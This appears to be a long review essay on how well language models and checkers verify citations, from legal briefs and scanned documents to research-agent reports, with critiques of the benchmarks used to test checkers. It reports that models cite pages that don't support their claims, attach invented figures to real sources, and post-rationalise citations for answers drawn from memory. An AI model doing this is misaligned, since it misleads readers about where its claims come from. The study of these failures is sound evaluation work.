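
Verma's models received the right text and misjudged it. A checker in practice may also have to find that text. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs and gave models up to 30 steps to look up each case in CourtListener, Free Law Project's database, and to search its text. They added some false descriptions of cases that language models had written. GPT-5 had the highest recall:

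| Error | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% |
| One or two words of a quotation have changed | 95.2% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 83.2% |
| The page is wrong | 52.8% |

The result for quotations contrasts with Verma's test, where GPT-5 often overlooked missing quotations. It probably did better here because it could search the text of the opinion, and a search with no match is strong evidence that a quotation is missing. These searches made up 37% of its actions. GPT-5 found 84% of all the errors when it could look things up and 58% when it could not. However, only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error.

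Wrong page numbers were again the hardest errors to catch, partly because the models lacked the information they needed. Public databases often omit the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so even a perfect reader would have missed some of these errors.

The same study tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code. Its flags were right much more often (76%), but it found fewer of the errors (63%). Its reported recall on wrong pages was 3.6%, with a margin of 14 points. That margin makes little sense for such a low figure, but the 3.6% is consistent with the system's overall recall. When the database did not recognise a reference, Claude Code often identified the case by its content, and it may have done little to check page numbers. Even a strong model may not check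 the cited location unless the system requires it to.

### A test on more recent models

*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the cited page to support the claim. It checks citations to pages of scanned documents such as letters, forms and reports. For each claim, one model call reads the page's text and another looks at the page's image. Only the cited page can count as evidence for the verdict. If the claim fails, the system also looks at up to two pages on either side, but only to suggest a correction. The program enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

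The team tested 928 citations, of which 318 were correct and 362 gave the wrong page. The rest had altered values, invented claims or claims that the page only partly supported. A program had scanned each document to make sure that a "wrong" page did not contain the claim.

| Model | Accuracy, one direct question | Accuracy, AtomCite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8% | 93.0% |
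| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.4% | 93.0% |

These figures, combined with the share of correct citations that each system accepted, imply that AtomCite caught 94% to 95% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 9% to 10% of the good ones. Even if all the errors it missed were wrong pages, it would have caught about 90% of those. Claude Opus 4.8, when asked directly, caught only about 77% of the bad citations, so the structure around the model mattered as much as the choice of model. All three models were less accurate when they checked the text without the image, because text recognition loses stamps, signatures and table layouts.

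This is far better than the recall on court opinions, but the difference doesn't measure how much models have improved, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. With one direct question, it caught about 91% of Qian and colleagues' bad citations and 56% of Verma's wrong pages. Most of the gap comes from the kind of claim being checked. The claims about scanned documents are mainly short facts, such as a date or an amount, that are either on the page or not. A legal rule can be phrased in many ways, and deciding whether a page supports it takes interpretation. Models therefore test support when the claim has a definite value to look for, and more often only recognise the topic when it doesn't.

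### Support in the reports of research agents

The same distinction between topic and support appears in what generators cite. Research agents are systems that run many web searches on a question and then write a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a checker for such reports at the consulting firm PwC. A program, without any model, reads the structure of the report, splits it into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. It then downloads every cited page, and each pair goes through three tests:

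1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the sentence? A language model decides this.
3. Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence? A language model decides this too, and counts anything missing or uncertain as unsupported.

The team ran 14 models as research agents. The table shows seven of them.

| Generator | Link works | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
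| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claim-citation pairs, depending on the model, passed the test of support. Three open-weight models did worse and often failed to produce a cited report. A reader who clicked a link and glanced at the page would nearly always be reassured. A checker that judged only the topic would give GPT-5.4 a score of 94%, while the test of support gives it 48%.

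The paper mentions 130 questions, but the rates at which the models produced a cited report are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered 30. Small differences between models may therefore be due to chance.

### Whether the measurement is too harsh

The method could make the reports look worse than they are. For the relevance test, the judging model received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the support test used the same shortened text. If it did, any fact that appeared only further down a long page was counted as unsupported, and the scores would partly measure the length of the sources. Such a cut would produce the pattern of high relevance and low support, since the opening of a page usually reveals its topic but not its details.

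The score also depends on how the program pairs sentences with citations. When a citation follows several sentences that have none, the program assigns it to all of them. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, and the source supports only the last two. The paragraph scores 50%, although the writer may have meant the citation to cover only those two. The rule is defensible for factual sentences, because a reader who doubts one has no other source to check. But it can unfairly lower the scores of introductions and conclusions that need no citation, and the description of the method includes no step that removes them.

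The model also checks each citation separately, so a sentence that needs two sources together, such as the earlier one about Liuzhou and Liaoyang, would fail both checks.

The judging model may also be too strict. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a follow-up by the same group, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as judges in this pipeline. They deliberately altered about 60% of the claims in a report on 25 topics, and a person reviewed all the labels. The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest alterations and nearly all of those with obvious ones, such as an added "not". Unlike in the legal test, their main fault was rejecting supported citations, which they did in 18% to 47% of cases.

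The choice of judge could change the results greatly. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported citations and, by the paper's other figures, accepted about 14% of the unsupported ones. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% and accepted about 2%. If *m* is the measured share of supported citations, *a* the share of supported citations that the judge accepts and *b* the share of unsupported ones it accepts, then

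true share = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

GPT-5.4's measured score of 48% would imply a true share of about 50% with the first judge and about 90% with the second. The original study doesn't name its judge. It can't have been as strict as GPT-OSS-120B, because Claude Opus 4.5's score of 77% would then imply a true share above 100%. At that score, the judge can hardly have rejected more than about a quarter of the supported citations in Claude Opus 4.5's reports. The developers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it was wrong.

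The follow-up contains some independent evidence that support really is low. Only 18.4% of the pairs in its test report counted as supported after human review, although about 40% of the claims were unaltered. So the cited pages supported at most about half of the unaltered claims, which a model had written with sources. This makes a strict judge an unlikely explanation for most of the failures, but the objections about pairing still stand because the same program formed these pairs.

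Leung and colleagues also found that judges disagreed more often about relevance than about support. The most common cause was a page on the right topic that contradicted the claim. Under the instructions, a page was relevant if it provided "supporting information", so some judges marked these pages as irrelevant. To score topic and support separately, a developer has to keep support out of the question about topic.

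### More searches, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research two of the agents could do before writing, by capping their tool calls (searches and similar actions) at seven different limits between 2 and 150. The table shows the share of pairs that passed the test of support at five of these limits.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
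| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall from 2 to 150 calls was 42 percentage points, while at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant throughout. The team attributes the fall to information overload, with the agents still finding suitable pages but losing track of which fact came from which page.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The paper doesn't report how many citations each figure covers. Claude's percentages at most levels fit samples of about 40 to 50. Its figures at 50 calls, for example, match 48 of 49 pages being relevant and 30 of 49 supporting the claim. A figure of 60% from 45 citations has a margin of error of about 14 points, and more if the citations come from only a few reports. Much of Claude's decline after 10 calls could therefore be chance.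 GPT-5.4's percentages fit larger samples, mostly of 100 or more, and its decline is too large for chance to explain easily. Half of that decline came between 2 and 10 calls.

Part of the decline could also come from the way support was measured. An agent that has read more pages may cite more of them for one sentence, and each citation has to support the whole sentence alone. It may also write longer paragraphs, in which one citation has to cover more sentences. To rule this out, the team would have to count citations per sentence at each level and judge each sentence's citations together.

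Rao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in invented links. Two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a single search. But Google's agent accounted for most of these, and OpenAI's invented only 3.5%, so a long search doesn't necessarily damage the citations.

### Tracing an error to one agent

A low score doesn't show a developer what to repair, because most research agents pass text through several models. In a typical design, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers combine the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. A fact or its citation can go missing at any handover.

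Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, locate the error by comparing each agent's output with what that agent received, not with the original web pages. For a given sentence, GPT-5 mini finds all the passages in the agent's input that support it, and then runs these tests in order:

1. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the agent has made a hallucination.
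2. If they support it only with the help of passages that carry no citation, the agent has relied on uncited input.
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is an uncited output.
4. If the sentence has citations, but the passages with those citations don't support it by themselves, its citations are insufficient.

If the sentence passes, this agent is not at fault, and the program repeats the tests on the agent that wrote the supporting passages. It continues this way until it finds an error or reaches a web page. Before running any tests, it discards sentences that need no citation, which avoids one of the problems with the earlier method.

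The team applied this to three open-source systems on 20 research questions. The results for Nvidia's AI-Q were:

| Part of AI-Q | Sampled outputs with an error | Share of the final report's errors that began here |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | none |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

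The researcher agent made errors more than twice as often as the orchestrator, yet the method attributed most of the final report's errors to the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues point out that much of what the other agents write never reaches the report. The method probably also contributes, because it starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method would count only the orchestrator's error. Fixing the orchestrator would therefore reveal some of the researcher's errors.

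A sentence can fail a citation check even when the agent had received evidence that supports it. In AI-Q's reports, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate ones. Only about 31% of the errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent had received material that supported the sentence, but the report cited the wrong source, too few sources or none. By these figures, about 13% of the sentences that needed a citation contained something invented, and 28% had a citation problem. A checker that only compares sentences with their cited pages would reject both kinds, although the second kind only needs a better citation.

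The other systems had different weaknesses. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator and the agent that writes the chapters introduced errors about equally often, and some citations pointed to internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, had adequate citations for only 7.1% of its sentences, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. It often attached an invented statistic to a real source, and a judge that recognised only the topic would accept such a citation.

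These results also rely on a model as the checker. When people classified 50 of AI-Q's sentences, their final labels matched the model's for 76%. Part of the difference comes from hard cases, because the annotators disagreed on some sentences and a third person had to decide. This accuracy is enough to show which agent needs attention, but not to determine which one caused a particular error.

Knowing where errors began suggested two repairs for AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the searchers' extracts, the most reliable text in the system, instead of the researcher's notes. The other added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of adequately cited sentences from 64.5% to just under 70% without reducing report quality. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so these gains of about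 5 points could be partly chance. The share of citations relevant to their sentence also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the added instruction.

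## Whether support shows where a claim came from

A citation can support a claim and still misrepresent where the model got it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model receives one passage that gives the answer and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. The model probably knows the answer from its training, so it may write "Berlin" from memory and then find and cite the passage that agrees. It would produce the same text if it had taken the answer from that passage.

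The example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, in which Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the claim. A post-rationalised citation is one that a model attaches to an answer it already had. If the model cites the passage on nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is wrong, and a support checker should catch it. But a post-rationalised citation of the first passage would pass the check.

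### When the origin matters

Readers who only want to know whether a claim is right can usually ignore its origin. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists question answering and fact-checking as uses that need only a supporting source. Paying authors for a model's use of their work requires knowing which sources influenced the output, and correcting a faulty model requires knowing both which sources support the output and which influenced it. The paper mainly discusses training documents, but the distinction also applies to passages that a model receives with a question.

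A claim's origin matters more when documents change. Suppose a shop's returns policy allows 30 days, and its chatbot remembers this from training. The chatbot cites the policy correctly, and nobody notices that its answer doesn't come from the policy. If the shop then shortens the period to 14 days, the chatbot may still answer "30 days" and cite the new policy. A support checker could catch the error then, but with evidence of the answer's origin, the shop would have known about the problem earlier.

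Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, go further and argue that a passage can't confirm a claim that didn't come from it. This seems too strong, because people often confirm a date they remember by looking it up. The confirmation is weaker if the model picked a passage that agreed with its claim and ignored others that did not, but a reader would need to see those other passages to know.

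### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, for post-rationalised citations. They gave it questions with five passages each, copied a short phrase (typically two to four tokens) from each answer into a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

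The last figure is hard to interpret, because the model may have continued to cite those passages for the original reason. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It had cited all such passages before the change and cited 79% to 90% of them afterward. The comparison is sound for relevant passages that the model had not cited before. When one of these was altered, the citation moved to it for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on questions about web text. These rates are probably lower than 57% partly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to displace the original one.

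In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available. Three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better than the original model, in a test that would probably have detected an improvement of 7 percentage points.

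These results show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. The model could have read the article about Ledger and then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing a passage that now contains the claim's words could count as following instructions. In the Ledger example, however, the added words don't mention the Joker, so a good support checker would reject the citation.

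Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to the other to see which parts made a citation more likely. The model seemed to mark a name, such as Uganda, that appeared in both the document and the question, and this mark strongly affected whether it cited the document. Internal activity at the answer mattered less than they expected. The main analysis covered one small model and simple questions about a single fact.

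### Replacing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues tested the origin of the answer instead of the movement of the citation. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages, with citations.
2. A program finds a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. The program replaces that value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
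4. The model answers the question again. If it gives the false value, the program labels the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, the label is memory.

For example, the program changed 1977 to 1952 in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of the altered passages. When the program changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model gave that year, which is false but matches the source.

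The team ran the test on 800 questions for each of six models. The program discarded answers that contained neither value, and most that contained both.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5% to 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1% to 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0% to 11.2% |
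| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4% to 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6% to 19.4% |

The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, although the differences between the three largest are less certain. Larger models remember more, which probably explains part of the rise. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value for 220 of the claims, and the program labelled 13.2% of these as coming from memory. It gave the same label to six (2.9%) of the 205 claims whose value the model couldn't produce. Either the passages helped the model remember those six values, or some of the labels are wrong. Llama's higher rate shows that size isn't the only factor.

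The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same as for their other claims. The presence of a citation was therefore almost no help in telling where a claim came from.

The rates also depend on how far the program moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
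| 18 to 40 years (standard) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to fall back on memory when the new date is implausible. In one case the edited passages gave 1866 for the founding of the Seljuk Empire, a medieval state, and the model answered 1037. Rejecting 1866 is good judgement and doesn't show that the model ignored the original passages. Abbas and colleagues therefore consider the smallest change the closest to a fair test, because a date only a few years off is still plausible. Better-written false passages might lower the rates further. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

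In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date with a note that the date looked wrong. The program counted these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Even a perfectly labelled test would show only what a model does when its memory and the passages disagree. When the model gave its original answer, the two agreed, and both may have contributed to it.

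### Why entailment checking did no better than chance

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether an entailment model could distinguish the memory claims from the others. The model scored each claim against every passage and kept the highest score. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 (0.5 is chance) for all six generators. Three other entailment models did little better. The team explains the failure as structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check.

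That explanation doesn't fit the experiment. The checker read the edited passages, which contradict the memory claims. For example, when the model wrote 1977, every passage that had contained 1977 now gave 1952. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 memory claims, but for 96.5% of the 373 cited claims that came from the passages. A program that searched the cited passage for the value would have flagged all 35 memory claims and only about 13 of the others, for an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment model scored 0.53 on the same task.

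So the experiment mainly shows that these entailment models were poor at checking dates. On average they gave memory claims a higher score (0.33) than claims whose value was in the cited passage (0.21), and both averages are low. They may have responded to the shared topic and overlooked the year, as the legal checkers often did with wrong pages. They may also have given higher scores to claims that are true in the real world. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that language models are more likely to classify a statement as following from a text if they have memorised the statement as true. In this experiment the memory claims were mostly true and the others mostly false, so the same bias would produce higher scores for the memory claims. It is uncertain whether small entailment models share this bias.

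A stronger checker would probably do much better. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to questions with false ones and asked models to grade candidate answers against them. GPT-5 accepted at least 98% of the false answers that matched the new references and rejected 92% to 99% of the true answers, which no longer matched. A checker with those rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.95. However, comparing a sentence with a short reference answer is easier than comparing it with a passage. GPT-4o accepted only 14% to 80% of the matching false answers, because it relied on its own knowledge.

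Other studies confirm that this depends on the model. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, gave seven models evidence that contradicted their prior knowledge. When a model had been confident and right before seeing the evidence, it kept its verdict in 30% to 72% of cases. Sun and colleagues count this as a success because they want true verdicts, but it is a failure for a support checker. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that models often keep their verdict even after the supporting evidence is removed. According to *InteGround* (2025), trained entailment models are less likely to fill in missing evidence from memory.

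But a checker could score perfectly on the edited passages and still be unable to tell where a claim came from. In ordinary use, the passage gives 1977 and the model would also answer 1977 from memory, so the citation supports the claim whichever source the model used. Abbas and colleagues are right about this, but their experiment doesn't test it. To test it, they would have to score the original answers against the original passages, using the labels from the edited run. A perfect support checker should then accept nearly every answer and score close to 0.5.

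### Measuring a source's influence

Detecting a claim's origin requires some information about how the model produced the answer. One approach is to remove a passage and see what changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) tests whether the answer or its citations change, while other methods measure how much less probable the claim becomes. On Abbas and colleagues' claims, removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, and removing all of them gave 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of text, scored 0.51 on the only model it was tested on. Removal works poorly when two passages give the same information, or when the model also learned it in training, because removing one passage then changes little even if the model used that passage.

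Comparing the model's word probabilities with and without the passages worked better. The team looked at the position of the disputed value and calculated the entropy of the model's predictions there:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all possible next words, and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one word has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more words. The signal is the change in entropy when the passages are removed. Suppose a model gives 1977 a probability of 90% without any passages. Adding them can't lower the entropy much, so the small change suggests that the year came from the model's memory. If the probability would otherwise be spread over twenty years, the passages make a large difference, which suggests that the year came from them. This signal had a mean AUROC of 0.79 across the six models, compared with 0.67 for a similar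 comparison averaged over the whole sentence.

Abbas and colleagues don't consider this accurate enough to act on. The signal shows what the model knew, which isn't the same as what it used. Of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages, it followed the edited passages for 191. Within this group, where a detector is most needed, the AUROC fell to 0.65. The 0.79 also applies only when the detector is told which value is in dispute. When it had to examine every number in the answer, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The method also needs word probabilities, which the team says developers of closed frontier models don't provide.

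Memory claims are also rare, so most flags are wrong. If missing a memory claim costs *c* times as much as a false flag, flagging pays only when

precision > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a false flag does as much harm as a miss, flagging reduces total harm only when more than half of the flags are right, but no model's precision exceeded 45%. If a miss does three times as much harm, more than 25% must be right. Flagging would then reduce total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by no more than 7.4% for the other models.

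The model's internal activity may contain more information about a claim's origin than its word probabilities do. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on examples whose answers could come only from memory or only from the text. The best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.96 on similar examples, but this fell to between 0.77 and 0.81 when memory and text disagreed. When both could supply the answer, one of the classifiers attributed 87% of answers to the text. Nobody knows how many of those attributions were right, because such answers have no independent label. The method also requires a separate classifier for each model and access to the model's internals.

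The substitution test works without such access and needs only one more answer per claim. The shop in the earlier example could change 30 days to 28 in a copy of its policy and see whether the chatbot's answer changes to match. Repeating this with many values would show how often the chatbot contradicts its documents, but not which of its past answers came from memory.

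## How far the tests of checkers can be trusted

Almost every accuracy figure for a checker comes from comparing its verdicts with labels that people assigned. If a label is wrong, the checker loses a point for reading the source correctly or gains one for repeating the annotator's mistake.

Seo and colleagues searched for such labels in 14 public benchmarks. After discarding unclear statements, they drew 1,749 pairs of a statement and a document, about half of which had the label "supported". Reviewing a pair took about four minutes, so the team let models choose the pairs that people would see:

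1. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B judged every pair and explained their verdicts.
2. The team kept the 40% of pairs on which at least one model disagreed with the label.
3. GPT-4o-mini graded the explanations for completeness, logic and soundness. Only 344 pairs had an explanation that passed all three tests.
4. Two of the paper's authors read each of these pairs with the model's explanation. They said whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable.

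The study found that 117 of the 1,749 pairs (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In another 68, the label was right and the model was wrong, often because it had overlooked a detail. For example, GPT-4o accepted a description of a man as his father's "youngest son" although the document didn't give the birth order.

The team sorted the ambiguous pairs by the main cause of the doubt:

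- **Context (37.7%).** The document leaves out something that the statement supplies. One statement is about the photographer Terry Richardson, but the document says only "Richardson".
- **Language (29.6%).** The wording allows more than one reading. A betting company said of a tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", and readers may disagree on whether this supports the statement that the company apologised.
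- **Knowledge (20.1%).** The reader needs a fact from elsewhere. A document lists the consonant ɲ in the Araona language, and the statement says that the language has the Spanish ñ. Only a reader who knows that the two symbols stand for the same sound would accept it.
- **Numbers (10.1%).** The verdict depends on rounding. A document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds, and the statement says "around 198".

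The remaining 2.5% had other causes.

The paper's counts imply that most of the wrong labels, at least 69 of the 117, marked a supported statement as unsupported. In one set of news summaries, the review raised the number of supported statements from 47 to 62 and lowered the number of unsupported ones from 47 to 21. Before the review, checkers lost points when they correctly accepted statements that had been mislabelled as unsupported.

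### MiniCheck's fall from second to fifth

The team compared nine checkers before and after the review. CLEARFACTS is the corrected set without the ambiguous pairs, and GRAYFACTS contains only the ambiguous pairs with their original labels. The table shows the macro F1 of six of the checkers, with each one's rank among all nine in brackets. MiniCheck here is a newer version with 7 billion parameters.

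| Checker | Before the review | CLEARFACTS | GRAYFACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

MiniCheck's exact rank means little because only half a point separates it from fourth place. Its position relative to o1 changed more clearly, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind. These models are now old, but the same problem can affect any comparison of checkers whose scores are close.

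On GRAYFACTS, o1 scored 9.4, less than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and far below the score of around 40 to 50 expected from random guessing. The way pairs were selected probably explains this. A pair could enter GRAYFACTS only if one of the four reviewing models had disagreed with its label, so any model that resembles those four will disagree with most of the labels too. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a checker handles ambiguity. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the benchmarks follow different conventions for unclear cases, but that would hardly push scores so far below chance.

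### What the review could not find

People re-examined a label only if a model disagreed with it, so they never rechecked a pair if the original annotator and all four models made the same mistake. About 350 other pairs kept their labels because GPT-4o-mini marked the models' explanations as faulty.

The hidden errors may also be skewed towards unsupported statements labelled "supported". The four models had instructions to accept a statement if the document "strongly implied" it. Models that read generously will object mainly to "unsupported" labels, so the review was less likely to catch wrong "supported" labels. The people also did not work independently of the models. They judged a model's explanation instead of labelling the pair from scratch, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but not to trust it fully.

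The team limited these problems in several ways. It used four reviewing models from three companies and left them out of the ranking. Two people read every selected pair, and many of their disagreements were reviewed in a second round. But the ranking still included o1, which comes from the same company as two of the reviewing models, and Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to a third. A correction could only move a label towards the verdict of one of the four reviewing models, so corrections could help o1 and Llama 3.3 70B more than MiniCheck. This may explain part of MiniCheck's fall.

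Seo and colleagues write that preliminary experiments found few problems among the pairs nobody reviewed, but give no figure. They also warn against applying their 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the data first. A better estimate would require people to label a random sample of the other 1,405 pairs without seeing any model's verdict.

Annotators also overlook errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from an existing dataset in which people had described the errors in each text. A model suggested further errors and the paper's authors reviewed them, which raised the total from 1,627 to 2,131. If a checker had found one of the 504 added errors, it would have counted as a false alarm under the original labels. The expanded labels still omit any errors that both the people and the model missed.

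### Worked examples and small checkers

Seo and colleagues also tested 12 general models with nine worked examples in the prompt, each containing a document, a statement, the reasoning and the verdict. All but one improved. GPT-4o's macro F1 on CLEARFACTS rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and o1 scored highest, at 88.7. Earlier studies had often compared small trained checkers with general models that received no examples, which made the small checkers look better.

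The gain may come partly from the new instructions rather than from the examples alone. Under the new prompt, the model had to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document, whereas the old prompt required only that the document strongly imply the statement. GPT-4o became stricter as a result, accepting at most 67% of the ambiguous pairs in each of the four categories, down from over 80%. Four other sets of examples gave GPT-4o scores between 86.4 and 87.4, so the choice of examples mattered little.

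MiniCheck lagged most where a checker had to combine several facts:

| Part of CLEARFACTS | o1 with examples | MiniCheck 7B | ClearCheck 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact (11 datasets) | 90.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| Hover (facts from several Wikipedia articles) | 87.9 | 76.8 | 84.3 |
| CoverBench (tables and other complex formats) | 78.5 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| All of CLEARFACTS | 88.7 | 81.2 | 83.8 |

The team trained its own small checker, ClearCheck, partly on 25,200 artificial examples, each of which combines facts from several Wikipedia articles into one statement. They made some examples unsupported by removing some of the articles or changing a detail. Training on these examples closed much of the gap on Hover but less than half of it on CoverBench. Small checkers are therefore still a reasonable choice for simple statements, but a sentence that draws on several passages or a table needs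 a stronger model.

### Wrong answer keys for extracted data

Goh and Mueller found the situation worse for extracted data. They write that every public benchmark they reviewed had a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent answers in its key, and that many apparent mistakes by models were really mistakes in the key. These are some of their examples:

- A message asks a student to return some questions before the examination date, 18/01/1960. The key gives this as a date of birth.
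- An advertisement invites people to sign up for a course "at 40567". The key gives the number as a ZIP code.
- A lease runs for five years from a stated day. The key gives the end date as "five years".
- Two sentences each report that a company acquired another's assets. The key lists "assets" as a financial entity for one sentence and not for the other.

They give no error rates, but the examples are plain enough for any reader to confirm.

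Mistakes in the answer key distort a checker's score most when the generator is good. Suppose a generator fills in 1,000 fields and gets 20 wrong, and the key is wrong about 20 other fields. The test then counts 40 errors. A perfect checker flags only the 20 real ones, so its measured recall is 50%.

Goh and Mueller checked their own four datasets with frontier models and by hand, but some answers still depend on judgement. For example, one text says a seminar has moved "NE Northeast", but the answer key has only "Northeast", so a generator that copies both words doesn't match the key.

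### What counts as an error

Even careful annotators need a rule for what counts as an error, and changing that rule can change which checker ranks first. In HALLMARK, the benchmark of invented references, Kim and colleagues included four types of error in references to real works, such as naming the wrong conference. When they left these references out, 12 of 20 checkers changed rank. When they counted flags on these references as false alarms, 16 changed rank and a different checker came first.

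The labelling rule also matters when a program assigns the labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared automatic labels with human labels for 900 pairs of factual questions and answers. Methods that required an answer to stay close to a reference answer mostly erred by marking correct answers as hallucinations. These methods checked whether an answer agreed with the reference text, although the benchmark was meant to measure whether the answer was true.

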